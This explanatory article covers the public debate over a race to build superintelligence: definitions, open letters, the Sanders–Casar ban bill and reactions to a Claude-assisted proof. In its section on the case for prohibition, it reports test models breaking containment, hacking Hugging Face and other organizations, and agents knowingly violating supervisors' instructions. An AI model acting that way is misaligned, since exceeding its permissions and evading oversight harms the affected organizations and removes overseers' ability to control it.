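# The race to superintelligence in public debate: work, freedom and human extinction

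## What superintelligence means and who is said to be racing to build it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would clearly outperform all people at essentially all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. Since 2023, researchers, company heads, politicians and celebrities have argued in public over whether AI companies are racing to build it and whether anyone should stop them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched the best-known text in the dispute, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition. Its preamble lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and control to human extinction.

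Much of the argument over superintelligence depends on what people mean by the word. A senator who wants to ban it and a president who wants to encourage it may have different machines in mind, as did two American politicians who spoke about it within a day of each other in September 2026.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means the stage before superintelligence, when AI can do most cognitive tasks about as well as capable people. The same AGI could do an accountant's work and a solicitor's, and clients would notice no drop in quality. Some writers set a higher standard, including Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who require in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AGI do most cognitive tasks at least as well as "the most competent humans".

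Superintelligence lies beyond that. One such system could out-argue the best barrister alive, find a proof that mathematicians have missed for a century and plan a campaign better than any general. No one knows how far ahead of people it would be. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is president of the Future of Life Institute, said that a cluster of AIs that are together smarter than all eight billion people "would certainly count", though this example doesn't set a minimum.

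Many people expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then improve on that research. For example, a model writes the training code for its successor, the successor writes better code for the next model, and after a few rounds the engineers mostly watch. Rendall and colleagues describe several such loops, including one in software, one in AI chip design and one in the capacity to manufacture those chips in bulk. If the loops feed each other quickly enough, the result would be an "intelligence explosion", a very fast rise in AI ability. They also note the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything.

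Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. If a hospital tells a system to cut waiting times and the system cancels the appointments of the patients who take longest to treat, it has met the target but not done what the hospital intended.

If the staff notice and try to switch the system off but can't, they have lost control of it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. That episode fell well short of full loss of control because people could still stop the models afterwards.

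Disempowerment means that people lose their influence over the economy, government and their own future, whether or not they survive. A country could go on holding elections while its ministers signed whatever an AI recommended, because no official could follow its reasoning any more. Alignment alone would not prevent this, because systems that did exactly what their owners wished could still disempower everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, warned that if the companies did succeed in controlling superintelligences, the machines would obey "a tiny handful of people".

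### From Good's machine to Bostrom's book

The idea of superintelligence is decades older than the companies said to be racing to build it. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could, in words quoted by CBS News, "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Good concluded that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones. He coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for this process.

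The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the modern word to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Rendall and colleagues count him among the writers who have argued that whoever reaches superintelligence first, a state or some other group, might be able to take over the world. A lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals permanently is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The prospect of gaining one created a reason to race to build the machine Good had described.

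### Definitions that pick out different machines

The Future of Life Institute has published two definitions of superintelligence for the same campaign. In the Statement, superintelligence "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the launch press release, now listed on the institute's website as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, it need only outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. In the same release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes systems that surpass most individuals across most tasks, which is a still lower bar.

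American legislators have worded their definition differently. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September 2026, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that neither chamber's version has become law. The definition in their announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" and any AI able to "destroy or disempower humanity". Their summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

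| Text | Whom the AI must beat | At what | Other way to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement (Future of Life Institute) | All humans, significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Press release (Hardin) | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| Bill as introduced (Orlando Advocate) | "Human" performance, with no person specified | Most domains | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |
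| Earlier summary (Sanders and Casar) | Nobody: matching human performance is enough | A broad range of domains or tasks | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |

The choice of definition affects which systems would be banned. Suppose a hypothetical drug company trains a system called Pipette to design molecules. Pipette is better at biochemistry than any human, and a malicious user could have it design a pathogen that would kill everyone, but it cannot draft a contract or plan a party. The bill would ban Pipette as artificial superintelligence because it is able to destroy humanity, even though it falls far short of both of the institute's definitions.

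The company then extends Pipette to law, engineering and finance, until it beats every living person at two thirds of all cognitive tasks, while humans still handle negotiation and teach small children. The press release's definition now covers Pipette, but the Statement's still does not, because two thirds is far short of "essentially all". A prohibition in the Statement's words would therefore still allow Pipette, whereas the bill would have covered it years earlier, when it could only do chemistry.

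"Human performance" is also ambiguous. It could mean the performance of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, and the sponsors' announcement does not specify which. A system would reach the first standard far sooner. The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" affects what would be banned. A system that equalled competent professionals in many fields but surpassed them in none would be an ordinary AGI. The early September wording would have banned it, but the later wording would do so only if the system could also disempower humanity.

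On 22 September, the day before Sanders introduced his bill, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A week later he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* adds a more practical motive, which is that AI had become unpopular and voters blamed it for electricity prices and lost jobs.

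The order's definition is the widest of all. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* quotes the order as applying the new term to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, such as spam filters. Trump's promise to encourage superintelligence is therefore poor evidence that the United States government has set out to build what Sanders wants to ban. The order also asked the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition within 60 days, so the official meaning may change again.

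### Which companies, and what they have declared

Alongside a list of fears, the Statement's preamble claims that "many leading AI companies" have the "stated goal" of building superintelligence in the coming decade, but it doesn't name them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence, according to CBS News. His experience at Anthropic gives his account some weight, but a departing employee's accusation is not the same as a company's stated goal.

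Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has warned that superintelligence is coming soon and that leaders must not allow a "handover" of society to AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". His warning shows that a senior executive at one of the competing firms takes the prospect seriously, but it does not establish whether Meta intends to build such a system in the Statement's sense.

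Giella also notes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic define the term differently, so two firms could both say they are pursuing superintelligence and mean different products. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the Statement, complained in the press release that big technology companies use "building 'Superintelligence'" to mean building AI that imitates people, hooks them on junk content and sells advertising.

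### Two races under one name

The phrase "the race to superintelligence" conflates two contests. In one, companies compete with each other for customers, investment and the most capable model. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, is referring to this contest when he says in the press release that AI corporations are "racing toward smarter-than-human AI". In the other, the United States competes with China. An executive order of November 2025, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, opens by describing America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that the country "continues to dominate globally". Rendall and colleagues quote the president's statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

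The race between American companies is separate from the race between America and China, since OpenAI could lose to Anthropic without America falling behind China. A US law could slow every American laboratory at once, so that none fell behind another, but it would not bind Chinese laboratories. Sanders and Casar appear to recognize this, since their bill combines the domestic ban with international agreements and export controls.

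The two countries may not be running the same race. The official American phrases above concern AI in general. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was more specific in 2024, when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who quote the recommendation, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and worry that American talk of a race could provoke one.

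In practice, people mix the race between companies with the race between countries. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The rivals he refers to are countries, but the innovation is largely the work of companies, including Meta.

### What the word "race" carries with it

A framing is a choice of description that emphasizes some features of a situation over others. It can influence what people conclude even when every statement in it is true. For example, "two firms are racing to build superintelligence" and "two firms sell competing software" might both accurately describe the same year, but a listener would draw different lessons from them.

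A race has a finish line and a winner, and anyone who slows down risks losing. Ordinary commerce mostly lacks these features. Car makers, for example, have competed for more than a century without a final winner. AI development would have a finish line if recursive self-improvement let the leader pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up, and a delay of a few months might then be decisive. Being first would matter much less if rivals could copy each breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

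Opponents of the race also use the image, but they change how it ends. Introducing his bill, Sanders said, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." Rendall and colleagues say that at most one country could win, and that the machine might be the winner if superintelligence escaped control.

### The positions and the fears

Those who want a prohibition say nobody should build superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Those who want to continue argue that someone will build it anyway, so the United States or the more careful companies should either win the race or use a lead in it to slow everyone down by agreement. A third camp argues that seeing AI as a race to superintelligence is a mistake and distracts from what the technology is actually doing.

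The economic fear is that machines will do nearly all work more cheaply than people, so that people can no longer earn a living by working. The political fear is that people will lose their freedom and their say in how they are governed, either to AI systems or to the few people who control them. The most serious fear is that a superintelligence beyond human control will kill everyone.

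## What researchers and public figures have said in open letters and statements

Campaigners and researchers have made much of their case through open letters. Between March 2023 and July 2026, signatories asked first for a pause in AI training, then for governments to treat the risk of extinction as a priority, then for a prohibition, and finally for a managed slowdown. In autumn 2026, several people inside the AI companies issued their own warnings.

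### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, standard AI textbook author Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Silicon Valley ignored the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

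On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three laboratories and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had not signed the pause letter but signed this statement, as did Bengio. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, didn't sign and said publicly that he disagreed.

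The second text was easier for a chief executive to sign than the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and still approve new training runs. The Center for AI Safety later described the statement's aim as establishing a consensus about risk, whereas the pause letter had called for a specific policy on a clear timetable. The statement did well by that standard, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

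### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute launched its Statement on 22 October 2025 with more than 700 names, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), although the institute's website lists the Statement under September 2025 and the launch press release under March 2026. A month before the launch, Altman had said that superintelligence could arrive within five years, and a group of AI researchers and workers had asked governments during the United Nations General Assembly to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026.

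The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably", and the project must have "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions must be met before the prohibition can be lifted. It would stay in place if nine in ten AI researchers trusted one laboratory's safety method but most voters still opposed superintelligence, or if voters were keen but researchers were split. The Statement says only that the prohibition should not be lifted "before" the conditions are met, so its signatories have not promised to lift it afterwards.

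The words "will be done" make the scientific condition more demanding than it looks. Researchers would have to agree that a safe method exists and that the people building superintelligence will use it. A method that works in one careful laboratory wouldn't be enough if a rival was likely to skip it to save three months.

The Statement leaves open who would enforce the prohibition and how anyone would establish that a consensus exists, among other questions. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House earlier that year, was among those who objected on X that it gave no details of how to implement a moratorium, which he thought would be hard. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out such details. The Center for AI Safety reported the exchange without judging it. Eleven months later, the Sanders–Casar bill supplied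 some of the missing details, including a federal agency. This fits Alexander's account, although nothing shows that the Statement led to the bill.

The demand follows a preamble headed "Context", which begins with the benefits AI tools may bring to health and prosperity and then lists fears. People usually quote obsolescence, lost freedom and extinction, but the Future of Life Institute also included disempowerment, loss of civil liberties and dignity, and risks to national security. The preamble describes all of these as "concerns" raised by the companies' goal, so signing does not mean predicting that any of them will come true.

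The preamble also gives the statement's purpose, which is to "create common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ten engineers at one company might each dread their project but keep quiet because they assume the other nine support it. Seeing all ten names on a public list would make each of them more willing to speak up at the next meeting, even though they would learn nothing new about AI.

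### Who signed, and how many

The signatories spanned an unusually wide political range. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's adviser, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hardin also names the former Irish president Mary Robinson, two American evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama. In *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the end of that month, the Future of Life Institute counted eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress from both parties. It also reported signatures from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

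The politicians the institute chose to name had all left office, so none would have to defend a vote on the subject. The three laboratory heads who had signed the extinction statement were not on the launch list. They had called the danger a priority, but a prohibition would have applied to their own plans.

The number of signatures passed 15,000 on the day of the launch and was close to 65,000 by the end of October. The Future of Life Institute gives a total of 134,015 in its list of open letters, whose newest entry dates from March 2026. The Statement's website has shown a lower total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The totals may differ because they were recorded on different dates or counted differently, so the higher one is best treated as the organizer's claim.

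The institute says it confirms every published name by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the list. It marks a signature as "verified" only when it has been in direct contact with the signatory or the signatory has publicly declared support. For most of the 134,015 signatures, the evidence is therefore an email confirmation and a staff review.

### What a signature shows

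The Center for AI Safety took the breadth of the list as proof that opinion was shifting, since critics used to dismiss superintelligence as a fringe worry. The list gives some support to this view. Bannon and Rice had not signed a letter together before, and public figures rarely sign on to a cause they expect to embarrass them. But signatories volunteer, and a researcher whose name is missing may disagree, may never have seen the text, or may fear an employer's reaction. The national poll that the institute released with the Statement is a better guide to public opinion, because pollsters choose whom to ask.

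The signatories also disagree about why they signed, and even about what they signed. Russell said in Hardin's press release that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same release that experts "want to ban it". Bengio wrote about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and so seems to consider it worth reaching. The actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far" and said that its power would by definition be beyond human control. If the two conditions for lifting the prohibition were ever met, Bengio might well support lifting it, but Fry would have no reason to.

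Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, signed the Statement, although he estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than one per cent to productivity over ten years, a very modest forecast by the standards of this debate. His signature does not mean that he has changed his mind. A person can doubt that anyone will build superintelligence soon and still prefer that nobody try, and a prohibition on something remote would restrict little in the meantime. Nobody can work out a probability of extinction by counting names either, because the list may include people who would put it at one in two and people who would put it at one in a million.

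### The letters of 2026

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. In March it published the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of principles shared by conservative, progressive and civil-society groups, which covered a broader subject than the institute's previous text. According to the institute's summary, people can either let AI replace them in ever more roles, which would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions", or use trustworthy AI to extend what they can do. The summary describes a race "to deploy AI" and does not mention superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy but dislikes what chatbots are doing to schools or jobs could easily support the Declaration.

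Economists organized separately. On 13 July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and several colleagues published *We Must Act Now*. It had more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the total was approaching 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Here too, people signed for different reasons. In the announcement by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto said that societies must redesign their political and economic systems today, before the full transformation arrives. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compared the situation to "driving in the fog" and wanted a joint effort to find out what was happening.

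In the same month, employees of the AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States government to help them pace AI progress through international action. Pacing means deliberately slowing development, usually by agreement, without banning it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, counted about 1,337 of these employees, including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and two start-ups, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence.

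This letter is stronger evidence than its size suggests. The signatories know the work at first hand, and many presumably hold shares that could lose value in a slowdown. They took their request to the government, which suggests they did not expect their employers to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same word in the title of an essay that September. Clark is hardly a neutral reporter here, because his own company's staff were among the signatories.

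### Pause, priority, prohibition, pacing

The demands are easier to compare using a hypothetical case. A laboratory is about to train a model called Ladder, which would be more capable than any earlier model but well short of superintelligence.

| Demand | Who would have to act | What would happen to Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Pause (March 2023) | The laboratories, or governments if they refused | Training waits at least six months |
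| Priority (May 2023) | Nobody in particular | Training goes ahead |
| Prohibition (October 2025) | Whoever could enforce it | Training goes ahead, unless the enforcers treat Ladder as a step in developing superintelligence |
| Pacing (July 2026) | The United States government, together with other countries | Training goes ahead, perhaps later or more slowly |

The prohibition could be permanent, whereas the pause might have ended after six months. But the prohibition might not apply to Ladder, which the pause would have stopped. That depends on whether "development" includes the earlier models on the way to superintelligence, which the Statement doesn't specify. A strict reading would stop a great deal of current research, while a loose one would let companies continue until the last step, which they might not recognise in time.

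Pacing and prohibition also differ on whether superintelligence is the goal. An engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier* may look forward to superintelligence but want another ten years to prepare for it. She could also sign the Statement if she expected both its conditions to be met eventually. The texts don't contradict each other, and Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed both the pause letter and the Statement.

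### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on 8 September 2026. The thread might have been seen as just another angry departure if Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the company, had not also posted. CBS News reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

Hubinger's post is in some ways the more telling of the two, because he described a mortal danger from the technology his own company builds while he was still working there. People who resign in public may have grievances, and they have an obvious reason to describe the place they left as dangerous. The two men seem to agree that the danger is serious and to disagree about what an employee should do.

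Other experts were divided, as they had been before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier, wrote the same day that the companies "can't even align or control their AIs today". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that current systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Bernie Sanders had made a statement about the Sanders–Casar bill on 3 September, five days before the thread, so Coxon's resignation did not prompt the bill.

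### Wang's "Superintelligence is arriving"

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was the most senior figure to give such a warning. On 22 November 2026 he wrote on X that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would greatly affect the world they would live in. The post had more than eight million views within half a day, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *'Superintelligence is arriving'*.

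Wang based his argument on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced two days earlier and had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes Wang as saying that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than proving it. He reasoned that models able to prove the hypothesis must be intelligent enough to automate AI research, so recursive self-improvement can begin. The remaining obstacles, he wrote, are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation".

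Wang's argument is weakest in the step from intelligence to research. A computer can check a proof line by line, but an idea for training a better model has to be tested in experiments that take chips, electricity and weeks of waiting. Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis, but most of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. If AI research depends on physical resources in a similar way, the obstacles Wang mentions in passing could take longer to overcome than the one he says is gone.

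### Whether the proof holds up

The proof that Wang relied on has passed a strict test. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Volunteers spent a day checking it, and on 21 November, the day before Wang's post, they certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

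Specialists in number theory had already confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, which rules out his having proved something easier under the same name. Several separately written programs checked the logic of the proof itself. Common Dreams called the claim "unverified" in its report on Wang, although the certificate was already public.

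The proof covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the article adds that by December nobody had published a complete account that humans could read. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge conceded the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it pays its million-dollar prize. The institute's president says in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*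 that it has not decided what to do about the prize, whose rules come from "a pre-AI era".

So the theorem is almost certainly true, and Wang was entitled to rely on it. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. That is remarkable, but Claude was working under an expert's direction, whereas Wang was writing about automating "all of AI research".

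### How people received Wang's warning

The reaction crossed party lines. Jon Favreau, Obama's former chief speechwriter, wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the AI laboratories. Megyn Kelly, a conservative broadcaster, asked how many more such warnings it would take. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. By contrast, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," and said the danger came from the people who control the software.

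In a post quoted by Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of Wang's essay but criticized Wang for not saying that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed that the companies stop training new frontier models at once while governments negotiate a deal with China. The long extracts in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* support his criticism. In them, Wang dismissed as "lazy" the view that superintelligence is inevitable and asked the industry for "meaningfully different actions", but he didn't say what those actions were.

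Wang was a little more specific the next day. He wrote that "this path is not inevitable", and pointed to Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and to the voluntary safety accord that the big AI companies had signed. He also cited Mark Zuckerberg's proposal that every laboratory devote the vast majority of its computing power to customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. This rule could at least be checked, but it would limit only the share of computing power used for self-improvement, not the total amount. A company that kept that share at a tenth while tripling its computing power would triple the amount it used for self-improvement. Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely because of AI, and Lichtenberg notes that it has raised the lower end of that range in every quarterly report since January.

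## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

People who want to prohibit superintelligence disagree about a good deal, but most of them rely on some version of one argument. It has five premises:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to control it.
3. If control failed, people could not undo the failure.
4. Narrower AI tools can deliver most of the benefits.
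5. The public has not consented to the risk.

Supporters of prohibition conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, at least until somebody learns how to control it and the public agrees to the attempt. The Statement on Superintelligence sets the same two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

### What each premise contributes

The claim that companies are trying to build superintelligence makes the question of prohibition urgent. If no company were anywhere near building it, a prohibition might still be a sensible precaution, but governments could reasonably deal with other problems first.

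Supporters' best evidence about control comes from incidents in the summer of 2026. The Hugging Face attack involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents looking for answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. MeriTalk adds that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access. So the leading companies cannot reliably contain the models they already have. The incidents are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because some began with a human mistake and researchers dispute whether control gets harder as systems improve.

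Irreversibility is the reason to prohibit superintelligence rather than strictly regulate it. Regulators usually learn from accidents. After an airliner crashes, investigators recover the flight recorders and the manufacturer fixes the fault in the rest of the fleet. Sanders has warned of an AI catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People were able to write better rules after Chernobyl, but they would not get that chance if a superintelligence permanently escaped control.

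Society gives up less by prohibiting superintelligence if narrower tools can provide some of the same benefits. If a specialized program can find new drugs, for example, patients lose little when nobody builds superintelligence.

Consent matters even if the danger is small. A drug company has to find volunteers before it tests a new medicine, but nobody could opt out of the risks of superintelligence. This argument only supports asking people first, though. If voters said yes, it would no longer be a reason against building superintelligence.

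### Where different supporters put the weight

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rest their case almost entirely on the premises that nobody knows how to control superintelligence and that humanity would not get a second chance. In an essay for the news site Zeteo, Soares writes that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". Someone who believes this hardly needs the other premises, because a cure for cancer would not help people whom superintelligence had killed, and public approval in a referendum would not make it safer.

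Many supporters hold a weaker view, that the risk is too great to take even if extinction is not the expected outcome. Soares says it has become a mainstream view among AI researchers that the chance of extinction is at least 10 per cent if people rush. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

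Stuart Russell also starts from the problem of control, but stresses that the companies should have to prove their systems safe. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he compares their plans to "playing Russian roulette", in which a player with one bullet in six chambers has a one-in-six chance of dying. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, although that phrase could cover outcomes short of extinction.

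Max Tegmark shares the worry about control, but his case for prohibition relies more on narrower tools. He has long argued that people can have AI that helps cure diseases without building machines to replace humans. This makes prohibition easier to promote, because he can present it as a choice between two kinds of AI.

The religious and conservative signatories vary, but many of them seem to care most about consent and human dignity, the second of which is not among the five premises. An evangelical pastor can object to a few companies deciding everyone's future without having a view on alignment. Steve Bannon has also sided with Sanders against data centres, according to Axios, and that position doesn't require a theory of superintelligence either.

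Russell's and Soares's positions would have the same effect for now, though they seem to conflict. Russell describes the Statement as a safety requirement, not a ban in the usual sense. But if nobody can build superintelligence safely by present methods, no company can meet that requirement and every company has to stop.

The Sanders–Casar bill could eventually forbid systems that Russell's and Soares's arguments might allow. In 2040, for example, a laboratory might present a wholly new kind of system with a proof that its operators can always shut it down. Russell's requirement would let the laboratory proceed if the proof was correct. Soares might also accept the system, since his prediction is about systems built with something like current techniques. The bill would still forbid it, because its ban is permanent.

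### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The Act, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, would begin with a pause. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above a threshold of training compute, or deploy one that had not yet been released. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

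After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent. It would come with a second ban, on what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including for a company's internal use. The listed characteristics include the capacity to:

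- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

A company that broke the law could be permanently dissolved through legal action, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some could also be banned from the AI industry for ten years. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built illegally.

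### How far the pause would reach

The threshold for the pause is 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. A company with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would have a total speed of 4 × 10^18 operations a second. It would cross the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take about three days.

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. GPT-4 came out three and a half years before Sanders introduced the bill. The pause would therefore cover models of a size that companies first trained years ago, as well as the largest new ones. A start-up that wanted to train its own equivalent of GPT-4 in 2027 would have to wait, even though the abilities of such a model would already be familiar.

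A low threshold for training compute gives regulators a margin of safety, because compute does not measure how dangerous a model is. The pause would stop only unreleased systems from being deployed, so people could keep using chatbots already on the market. The ban on precursors could still remove those chatbots if they showed one of the listed characteristics.

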